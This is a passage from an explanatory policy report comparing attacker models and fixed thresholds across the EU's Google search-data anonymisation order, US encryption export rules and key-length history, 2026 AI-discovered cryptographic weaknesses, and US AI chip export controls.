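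Raising the threshold from 50 users to 100 would have removed little more of the data, since PPC Land puts the additional loss at less than 10 percentage points of unique queries. But the Commission also had proposals for lighter filtering. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* describes filters that remove fewer than 5 per cent of distinct queries and caught every problem in a manual review of thousands of queries.

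Alphabet made a new offer in May 2026. It would keep rare queries but replace each with the most similar query that 30 people had typed. The Dundrum query would become "dundrum to red cow", which no longer mentions a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10 per cent of unique queries would keep their original wording over 13 months, and rejected the offer.

### From "residual" to "insignificant" risk

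The anonymisation requirement protects only the person who typed a query. If Alice searches for Bob's full name, nobody should be able to find out that Alice did so, but rivals may see Bob's name. The dataset therefore contains personal data about people named in queries, so the GDPR applies to it even after Google has anonymised it. Alphabet's original method tried to remove all personal data from the text of queries, which partly explains why it deleted so much.

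The Commission allows the technical steps to leave a "residual" risk. Its expert advisers listed three attacks, any of which would show that the risk was higher than that:

- An attacker chooses a particular person and has a significant probability of finding some of that person's searches, with high certainty.
- An attacker picks a search record at random and has a significant probability of identifying who made it, with high certainty.
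- An attacker identifies a large number of users with high certainty, using reasonably simple methods.

The attacker could be the company that receives the data, a malicious employee or an outsider who obtains it. Desfontaines worried mainly about employees looking for people they know, and about product teams that might add search data to other datasets in breach of their contract.

These criteria are much more specific than "shall be anonymised", and they require a success rate, so a few alarming examples are not enough to decide whether Google has failed. But the Commission gave no figures for "significant", "high" or "large". A tester who finds 3 per cent of targeted users therefore cannot tell whether that counts as failure, unlike a drug company, which can compare its estimate with a threshold of 0.09. More attacks will also count as "reasonably simple" as AI agents improve.

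Contracts and audits are supposed to make the residual risk "insignificant". A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of operation there or more than €50 million in investment. It must keep the data in a separate computing environment, log all access, and delete the data after 13 months. It may use the data only to improve its search service, and may not link it to other records or try to identify anyone. AI chatbots with a search function qualify, but their developers may not train general-purpose models on the data. An independent auditor must approve the recipient's controls before it receives any data, then check compliance within six months and every year after that. The Commission can order extra audits.

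A recipient caught cheating would lose valuable data and the money it had spent preparing to use it. This makes cheating less likely, but nobody has estimated by how much. In *Anonymous Enough to Share, Personal Enough to Police?*, digidata wrote of the April draft that the last step, from "risky but transformed" to "safe enough to share", is institutional and depends partly on what happens to a recipient that breaks the rules.

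Alphabet argued that identification must be practically impossible before the data leaves Google, and that a contract cannot make up for data that still identifies people. It doubted that anyone could reliably detect a breach, and pointed out that recipients have their own search logs, often about the same people. The Commission relied on joint draft guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR (European Commission and EDPB, 2025). These allow contracts to complement technical changes and, where several methods would work, favour the one that keeps the data most useful.

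The order fits less well with the EDPB's separate draft on anonymisation, under which contracts cannot replace technical measures. This is not a problem for most users, because the technical measures provide most of their protection. But the few whose searches still identify them are protected only by the contract. Desfontaines accepts such cases if they make up a very low fraction of records, while under the EDPB's draft even one may be too many. The Commission could reply that audits make its contracts unusually reliable. That is a reasonable answer for a company that could lose its business by breaking the contract, but not for a thief, who isn't bound by it.

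### The two-hour attack

The Commission published its draft measures on 16 April 2026. Eleven days later, Alphabet told a Politico newsletter that its security team had linked individual queries to named users in less than two hours, including some with sensitive details such as a pregnancy. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* attributes the same claim to the Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii, whose red team carried out the attack.

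According to PPC Land, Alphabet tested the draft for at least two months on one week of Irish search data, using 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts, and enough computing power to require managers' approval. In a long reply in the decision, the Commission objected that the testers already knew the dataset and faced none of the access controls, logging or incident detection that recipients must have. It cited a 2023 Google blog post that distinguishes simulating an attack on a whole system from testing one component, and argued that Alphabet had only tested a component. It also found that Alphabet had demonstrated none of the three attacks, since its examples were carefully chosen worst cases.

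The two sides were using different attacker models:

| Part | The Commission's model | Alphabet's test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A recipient, a malicious employee or an outsider | 10–15 engineers and outside experts |
| Resources | What a recipient would realistically spend | Extensive computing power |
| Access | A separate, logged and audited environment | The data without those controls |
| Outside knowledge | Contract forbids linking to other records | Prior knowledge of the dataset |
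| Success event | Finding a chosen person, the author of a random record, or many users | Identifying any user |
| Acceptable probability | Below "significant", then "insignificant" after contracts | Practically zero |
| Time horizon | 13 months of data, with reviews every two years | One week of data, tested for two months |

The Commission's objection about effort is weaker than it appears. Alphabet had announced its two-hour result by 27 April, so most of the two months came after the attack. Even if 15 engineers all worked for the full two hours, the attack took 30 hours of labour, plus any preparation. Desfontaines considers Alphabet's resources greater than any recipient would realistically use, but the order's pricing rules provide for recipients with an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, which could easily spare 15 engineers.

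Alphabet's test left out the contractual safeguards, but this also matters less than the Commission suggests. The Commission defines residual risk as the risk that remains after the technical measures, before the contracts are considered, so a test of that risk should leave the contracts out. The safeguards are relevant to whether the remaining risk is insignificant, and Alphabet's test provides no evidence on that.

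The complaint about hand-picked cases is much harder for Alphabet to answer. Google knows which signed-in user made each search, so it could have checked its guesses and reported how many were right. Desfontaines writes that Google largely did not do this or measure how certain its guesses were. Without such a check, a query containing a woman's name and the word "pregnancy" could have come from her, her sister or a colleague. Google also has a commercial interest in keeping the data from its rivals, which is another reason to want a success rate and not just examples.

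Alphabet provided one count, of about 2,400 queries that contained both a name and an exact address in a week of data from the whole European Economic Area. The Commission took this as evidence that such queries are exceedingly rare, and noted that some of the addresses might belong to doctors' offices. At the same rate, the 13 months of data that a recipient may keep would contain about 135,000 such queries. But Alphabet counted them without applying the allow list, which would delete most private addresses, so a recipient would probably get far fewer.

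### The AOL precedent and the Commission's tests

Both sides cited AOL's 2006 release of search logs, in which a code replaced each user's name. The code was the same for all of a user's searches, so an attacker could link them. The New York Times identified one user by combining queries about numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a housing development. The Next Web's article treats the case as a warning about the Commission's method, since modern search data is far more detailed. But the order removes the code that links a user's searches, and the counterproposal in Tech Policy Press argues that this step alone would have prevented the AOL attack.

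The Commission's two outside experts concentrated on the risk that an attacker could still work out which records came from the same person. In one experiment, a language model sorted queries from the same region, language and device type into likely sessions and searched for sensitive and identifying material. The experts then reviewed by hand the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible sessions. PPC Land reports that many of the groupings were wrong and that none of the correct ones directly identified anyone.

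The other experiment measured how often an attacker could correctly link queries, depending on their similarity and the size of the group. For queries on a similar topic in a group of 1,000, the success rate was as low as 10 per cent. For dissimilar queries, it was close to a random guess. This is good evidence against a repeat of the AOL attack, which relied on linking dissimilar queries, such as those about numb fingers and a landscaper. Very similar queries are easier to link but usually reveal less in combination. For example, an attacker who already has "hiv clinic leuven" learns almost nothing from "hiv clinic".

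Alphabet found an error in the experts' report. The report gave a 20 per cent success rate for linking very similar queries in a group of 5,000 queries, but that rate was for groups of 50,000. The correct figure for 5,000 was about 50 per cent. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect the findings. But it matters for people in the smallest groups, because a thousand users might make a few thousand searches in a day, and an attacker could probably link their very similar queries at least half the time. The 20 per cent rate is more realistic for a group of 29,000 users, who would make more than 50,000 queries at two each.

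The experiments were also narrow. Five sessions are too few to estimate how often an attack succeeds, and Alphabet complained that the experts had focused on English queries made on the same day. The Commission argued that a real attacker could not tell which groupings were correct. That claim needs testing, because Wen and Li found that language models can often distinguish their correct identifications from their incorrect ones. The tests were not fully independent either, because Desfontaines had helped design the measures and took part in the Commission's experiments on them.

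The two sides mostly tested different attacks. Alphabet looked for single queries that identified their author, while the experts tried to link queries together. In PPC Land's account, neither side reported how often a randomly chosen query reveals who typed it, although that is one of the Commission's three criteria.

Alphabet also controlled the data that the Commission's experts needed. The experts requested it on 11 February and got usable access on 8 April, eight days before the draft measures came out. At one point Alphabet told the Commission that its testing environment had no room for more accounts. Alphabet said that it had never intended the environment for privacy testing and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty. Whatever the reason for the delay, Google's red team had much more time and access than the Commission's.

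### Revisions, critics and the appeal

Alphabet's attacks improved the order. Desfontaines writes that the Commission changed the measures whenever Google's experiments suggested more than residual risk. It excluded links from advertisements, used much larger regions and raised the minimum group size above the 50 in the April draft. It also limited sessions to three queries and replaced exact viewing times with five broad ranges. Rivals will receive the data at least seven days after a search, rather than daily in near real time as the draft had proposed. The two-hour result therefore applies to an earlier version, and Alphabet would have to repeat the attack on the final one to show that it is unsafe.

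On 11 June, Alphabet proposed taking 60 days to develop better measures with a panel of privacy advisers, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA gives it six months to finish such a case, with no exceptions. It added that the power to reopen a decision is meant for new facts or ineffective measures, and that using it to gain time would be an abuse. The refusal may be legally correct, but the Commission therefore set the final thresholds without the independent test.

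The public had even less time. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, pointed out that the Commission allowed only two weeks for comments on its first concrete illustration of how it approaches anonymisation under EU digital law. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) suggested improvements to the anonymisation framework, the scope of the data and the process for sharing it. CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) supported the data sharing but warned that the EU was working out what anonymisation means in three places at once, and not always consistently.

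The Commission received more than 140 contributions, but they are a poor measure of independent opinion. PPC Land reports that Alphabet contacted more than 60 outside parties, including privacy academics and think tanks, and that at least 30 of them then made submissions or contacted the Commission. Alphabet confirmed it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every contribution on its merits.

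The November intruder test by d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues shows why the undefined words in the criteria matter. Their success rate of 0.094 per cent is hardly a "significant probability" of finding a chosen person. But if the order's dataset proved equally vulnerable, an attacker who targeted 100 million users would identify about 94,000 of them, for just under €10 million in total. The Commission has not said whether that would be a "large number", or whether the method would count as "reasonably simple".

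The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the case earlier if independent tests produce new facts. On 29 September 2026, Google challenged the order in court in Luxembourg and asked for it to be suspended while the case is pending, as The News International (2026) reported. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes the company's objection that it would have to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization".

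Google also warns of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The risk is real, because a court cannot undo what an employee has learned from seeing a neighbour's searches. But it is smaller than with a public file, because recipients must keep the data in one place and eventually delete it. There appears to have been no ruling on the suspension by early December. Google has until January 2027 to set its final prices, and Desfontaines expects that rivals could start receiving data early that year.

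## Encryption strength in export controls

The Commission's order does not define "significant" or "reasonably simple", so its critics and supporters can keep arguing about whether an attack counts. In US export law, regulators instead chose specific key lengths long ago and have hardly changed them. A product comes under export control if its encryption is too strong, but a company that encrypts controlled technical data strongly enough can send it abroad without the law treating the transfer as an export.

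A key is the secret string of bits that makes an encrypted message readable again. An attacker with no better method uses brute force, which means trying every key in turn. On average, the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the work.

### Products with too much encryption

In the mid-1990s, the US generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Longer keys needed case-by-case approval, which officials gave for some uses of the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), such as financial transactions. They raised the general limit to 56 bits at the end of the decade. The main limits that apply today already appear in a 2001 copy of the *Commerce Control List*, the US list of controlled civilian and dual-use goods.

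Under the thresholds in BIS's *Key Length*, a product comes under the main encryption entry if it uses a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, of more than 56 bits. Public-key systems use two related keys, so that strangers can communicate without first sharing a secret. For these, the limit is 512 bits if security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as in RSA, and 112 bits for elliptic curves, a newer method. The limits differ because attackers have shortcuts against public-key systems. The best known general attack on an elliptic curve takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 112-bit key takes about 2^56 steps to break, the same number as trying every 56-bit symmetric key.

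The rules that set these figures don't specify an attacker, and neither do the limits on chip performance that BIS later adopted. The obvious candidate is the US government, which wanted to be able to read encrypted messages. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the government refused to license secure products for export unless they gave law enforcement a way to recover the keys. But other people can also break a key that is short enough for an intelligence agency to break. Two French graduate students recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser encryption in a few days, using idle computers at their school.

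The 56-bit limit now covers almost all modern encryption, but it prohibits very little. BIS tells exporters that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under License Exception ENC, the usual route for such products, and that free apps available to everyone are outside the regulations. The limit mainly determines which companies have paperwork to do. The 512-bit limit for factoring looks odd because it covers some keys that outsiders can break. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number set as a public challenge, but a product with 800-bit RSA keys is still controlled.

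### The attacker budgets of 1996

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated how long a key had to be to resist attackers with different budgets. They considered ordinary computers, reprogrammable chips that cost $200 and tested 30 million DES keys a second, and custom chips that cost $10 and tested 200 million. Custom chips were far cheaper per key tested, but only a well-funded organisation could afford to design them.

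| Attacker | Budget | Tool | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Tiny | Borrowed computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | Reprogrammable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | Reprogrammable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Reprogrammable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 |
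| | | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | |
| Big company | $10 million | Reprogrammable chips | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 |
| | | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

Blaze and colleagues specified most of an attacker model, with actors, their resources and a success event, the recovery of one key. They used an acceptable cost in place of an acceptable probability. The intelligence agency in their model would need about 70 days and $19 million to recover each 75-bit key, so it could recover only five a year. Blaze and colleagues thought few secrets were worth that much.

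"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 90 bits for new systems, so that data would stay secure for 20 years. It took 75 bits as the minimum for 1995 and added about 14, on the assumption that the computing power available for a given price would double every 18 months. Applied backwards, the same rule gives a minimum of 61 bits for 1975, when IBM's design for DES became public. DES used 56-bit keys, so by this standard it was five bits too short from the beginning.

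The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the meeting behind the report, and software companies had an interest in looser export limits. The calculation is easy to check, though, and its main weakness is that it may underestimate the attacker, because it assumes that nobody finds a shortcut that avoids trying the keys. Blaze and colleagues note that cryptographers consider this "a rash assumption", and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long as needed to resist brute force.

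### Deep Crack

DES has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. A machine that tests 90 billion keys a second takes a little over nine days to try them all, and on average finds the right key in half that time.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built such a machine because US officials said decrypting one DES message would take months and a multimillion-dollar network of computers. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a senior Justice Department official, Robert Litt, was still denying on 8 June 1998 that the FBI could crack DES. Five weeks later, the EFF's machine, nicknamed Deep Crack, won a public code-breaking contest. The EFF reported that the machine had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build.

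Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist, records that Deep Crack tested an average of 88.8 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours, having tried 24.8 per cent of the keys. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". Finding the key this quickly was somewhat lucky, since the average search would have taken about four and a half days.

The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet. Diffie pointed out that nobody could conceal such a large collaboration, so nobody could use it against a message that was really secret. A single machine in a private building can be operated without outsiders knowing.

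The 1996 table estimates that a corporate department with $300,000 would take an average of 19 days to find a key with reprogrammable chips, or three hours with custom ones. Deep Crack used custom chips and was about 36 times slower than that forecast, probably in part because, as Rambus explains, most of the money went on one-off research and design. An error of that size amounts to about five bits of key length, so a designer can allow for it by making the key a few bits longer. In the hospital's case, by contrast, a twentyfold change in the attacker's budget was enough to reverse the result.

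### Why 128 bits withstands any budget

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, has keys of at least 128 bits. The strongest attacker in the 1996 table, an intelligence agency, needed 12 seconds to find a 56-bit key. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits, so the same attacker's search would take 2^72 times as long, or about 1.8 quadrillion years.

If computing power per dollar has doubled every 18 months since late 1995, the agency's $300 million now buys about 1.7 million times as much computing power, and the search takes around a billion years. With $300 billion, it would still take a million years. By the reasoning of Blaze and colleagues, the 53 bits between 75 and 128 offset about 80 years of progress in computing, so 128 bits should be enough against brute force until about 2075.

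A user can get this protection by encrypting with a 128-bit key instead of a 40-bit one, which takes little more computing and leaves the decrypted file unchanged. Most of the privacy techniques in the earlier sections make the data less useful as they add protection. If a hospital makes its groups ten times larger, for example, researchers lose detail they need.

### Encrypted transfers that are not exports

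Suppose an engineering firm in Ohio wants to back up export-controlled aircraft drawings to a server in Ireland. Sending them abroad would normally be an export, but under two US rules it is not if the firm encrypts the drawings properly. The first rule is in the Export Administration Regulations and took effect in 2016 (BIS, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*). The second covers arms and is in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department announced it in the Federal Register (2019), and eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* has the current text.

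| Condition | EAR 734.18(a)(5) | ITAR 120.54(a)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Unclassified technology or software | Unclassified technical data |
| Method | End-to-end encryption | End-to-end encryption |
| Strength | Modules that meet the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, used in line with current NIST guidance, or "equally or more effective" means | The same modules and guidance, or other means at least comparable to the 128 bits of AES-128 |
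| Places | Not intentionally stored in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo | Not intentionally sent to a person in, or stored in, a proscribed country, and not sent from one |
| Recipient | The originator or another intended recipient | The originator, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to have the data |

End-to-end encryption means that the data stays encrypted from the sender, or the sender's own network in the same country, to the recipient or the recipient's network. Nobody may give a third party the means to decrypt it. The Ohio firm meets this condition if it encrypts the drawings itself and keeps the key, but not if the cloud company encrypts them on arrival and holds the key, as many storage services do.

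Both rules add that the ability to access properly encrypted data does not count as a release or export. If a foreign official copied the firm's whole encrypted backup, the firm would have exported nothing under the rules. The implied attacker is therefore anyone who has the encrypted file but not the key, however much time and money they have. 128-bit security is enough to stop nearly all such attackers from finding the key by brute force.

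### Stolen keys, insiders and stored messages

An attacker who gets the key does not need to search for it. The rules address this mainly by banning the provision of keys to third parties and by referring to NIST's guidance on key management. They are harder to apply to theft. If a thief hired by a foreign government breaks into the firm's network and takes the key, that government can read the drawings. But the firm did not "provide" the means of decryption, so on a natural reading the transfer was still not an export.

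The ITAR's condition on recipients excludes unauthorised people, but encryption also cannot stop an authorised engineer from decrypting a drawing and photographing the screen. Neither rule measures the chance of theft or an insider leak, and key length does not affect it. AI developers' security levels for model weights have to address both threats directly.

The rules also do not specify how long the encryption must resist attack. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and wait for a better method of decrypting it, an approach known as "harvest now, decrypt later", and the firm cannot re-encrypt the attacker's copy. The restrictions on countries give only partial protection because, under both rules, data passing through the internet does not count as stored in the countries it crosses, where an eavesdropper can copy it.

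How much this matters depends on how the sender shares the key. If the Ohio firm encrypts its own backup and keeps the AES key, an attacker has to break AES. If it emails the drawings to an authorised customer, its software will usually set up a new AES key through a public-key system, and an attacker who recorded the exchange can attack that system instead. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve systems. The post-quantum standards that NIST released in 2024 are meant to resist such a computer.

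### Attacks published in 2026

The first results of the year did not seriously weaken the benchmark. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that an AI model had improved the best known attack on a reduced form of AES. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack works on seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At Deep Crack's speed of 90 billion a second, those encryptions would take about 14 trillion years. The same model seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, but nobody had deployed it.

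On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, which underlie NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and these standards depend on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. An Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size than expected.

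In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones against the actual standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards. As with the cryptographic definition of "negligible", a good growth rate does not guarantee that an attack is practical at the sizes people use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

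The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make the standards easier to break. It still recommends continuing to adopt them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition.

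### The unpublished findings

In a joint statement on 2 December, US security agencies said that further discoveries by AI companies affected some cryptography now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum encryption at once, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A presidential order of June 2026 had given agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange, and until 2031 for digital signatures.

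The agencies did not name the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred them in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* from the NSA's list of algorithms to find and replace. The list includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. He concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack needs no quantum computer. The inference is good but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe any of the algorithms as broken, and that the NSA had not approved them for its most sensitive systems anyway.

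On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses, and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

If the new attack is real, its consequences for the Ohio firm depend on which part of the strength condition the firm relies on. A 256-bit elliptic curve normally counts as 128 bits of symmetric strength. If the firm relies on the ITAR's 128-bit comparison, it may no longer meet the condition when it uses such a curve to send drawings to a customer. If it relies on approved modules and current NIST guidance, it would still comply until NIST changes the guidance, even if a foreign agency could already read the traffic. The attack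 does not affect the backup encrypted under the firm's own AES key.

The harm from waiting also depends on how long the secret matters. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin observes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't mind if someone reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years. Aircraft drawings are somewhere in between. A design may stay in service for decades, so a firm that sent drawings encrypted using a 256-bit curve in 2020 has some reason to worry about who recorded them.

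### Why the benchmark has lasted

The 128-bit key length has survived more scrutiny than most of privacy law's translations of risk standards into attacker models, mainly because each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender. A designer can underestimate the attacker's resources by a factor of a billion and make up the difference with 30 extra bits. Nobody has to decide whether the attacker is a hacker or an intelligence agency, because the same key stops both.

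Key-length calculations account only for brute-force attacks, so someone also has to keep looking for shortcuts. Cryptographers have traditionally done this in public. The EFF published Deep Crack's complete design, but only on paper, because US export controls might have made it a crime to put it online. Contests for breaking DES and factoring RSA numbers gave everyone the same targets and answers that anyone could check. A failed attack is therefore more informative than one on an anonymised file, where a tester may not know whether a match is correct.

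When an attack succeeds, NIST can raise the requirement in the transfer rules without a new export regulation, because the rules refer to "current" NIST publications and to the "successors" of FIPS 140-2. CyberScoop reports that NIST was due to deprecate RSA and other older methods by 2030. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST will soon issue a faster timetable. The limits for products have no such link to NIST and have stayed at 56 and 512 bits since at least 2001, mainly because little depends on them.

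The December findings weaken the public part of this arrangement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Secrecy is defensible while so many systems still use the affected algorithms, but it means exporters have to guess at the strength of an elliptic curve from an NSA list, whereas they could check the calculation for DES on a pocket calculator. Soghoian adds that NIST's statement names no algorithms and does not seem to address the private findings.

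The secrecy may continue. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography, and wants security clearances and a "first look" at results if the research resumes. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the possible rules would limit commercial users' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses with AI. The panel that reviewed the lattice results had asked the companies for more openness, including reports on which systems had resisted attack and how much effort each attempt had taken.

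## Fixed quantities in export controls: chips, training compute and bulk personal data

US limits on AI chips, model weights and personal data resemble the 56-bit limit on encryption products. Each is a fixed quantity, a legal limit that states a measurable amount without specifying an attacker. An exporter can check the amount on a data sheet or by counting the people in a file, but this doesn't show what an adversary could do with slightly less than the limit. That matters because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed products to fall just outside the chip limits.

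### How BIS measures a chip

To train or run an AI model, a chip mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of this work with the length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Chips generally process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, so the formula often gives the same result for both. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest.

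Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the US Bureau of Industry and Security's limit of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the limit.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. It is about 6.0 for the A100 and 2.9 for the H20. BIS added it in 2023 so that buyers could not avoid the limit by using many small, efficient chips. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 comes under the main control with a TPP as low as 1,600.

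### Limits and redesigns, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to send a chip to China if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with its faster H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. Link speed matters when thousands of chips train one model together, but each modified chip still computed as fast as the original.

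BIS dropped the link condition a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also simplified the calculation, after a commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. A new, lower band of limits covered chips just below the main one, and exporters had to notify BIS before selling some of these, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The lower band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, met neither set of conditions.

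The H20 was slow at training models but good at running them. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed often determines how fast it can answer. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100's 3,350. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speed. In July, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences.

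This table uses the manufacturers' figures for speed.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Link, GB a second | Memory, GB a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 896 | 6,000 |

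In January 2026, BIS seems to have chosen a limit to fit existing chips instead. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some exports to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the TPP limit.

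The exporter may send China no more than half as many units as it ships to customers in the United States, and must show that the sales would not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export. The buyer must screen its users, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The 50 per cent cap protects a relative lead rather than setting a safe amount. If American customers bought a million H200s, BIS could approve half a million for China. BIS still presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre abroad, so a Beijing developer has a better chance of getting H200s for use in Beijing than in Malaysia. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies have needed a licence wherever they are since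 November 2023.

### Smuggling and the red flags

A performance limit does not stop a buyer who lies about where the chips are going. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can observe so little of the smuggling.

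Whether a deceived seller needed a licence can depend on the seller's "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability. NYU Compliance & Enforcement dates this wording to 1996 in the export rules and 1988 in US foreign bribery law, and says that in practice the question is "What did you really think was happening?"

Under BIS's procedure, an exporter looks for "red flags", circumstances that should arouse suspicion, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. If there are none, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says. If there are some, the exporter must inquire and then reconsider the whole sale. If doubts remain, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. One of the 29 flags on BIS's general list sets a numerical threshold for factories, which should be suspicious if a Chinese customer's product will combine high-bandwidth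 memory with more than 50 billion transistors.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven flags for AI chips. They include a customer that received no such chips before October 2022, an end user whose address is a law office, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that have at least 10 megawatts of power for servers with advanced chips, enough to run roughly 8,000 H100s.

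The flags describe how a smuggler behaves but don't specify how capable the smuggler is. A competent smuggler can read the same list and avoid the flags by taking over an established company and renting a real data centre. The flag about October 2022 also applies to every honest AI company founded since then. The lists are probably most useful against sellers who would prefer not to ask about their buyers, because a seller who ignored several flags will find it hard to deny knowledge later.

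### Rented computing and the remote-access rule

A Chinese developer can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet instead of smuggling them. Under the 2025 guidance, a chip exporter that knew a data centre would train models for Chinese companies might need a licence, but only if it also knew that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That use is very hard to establish for a general-purpose model.

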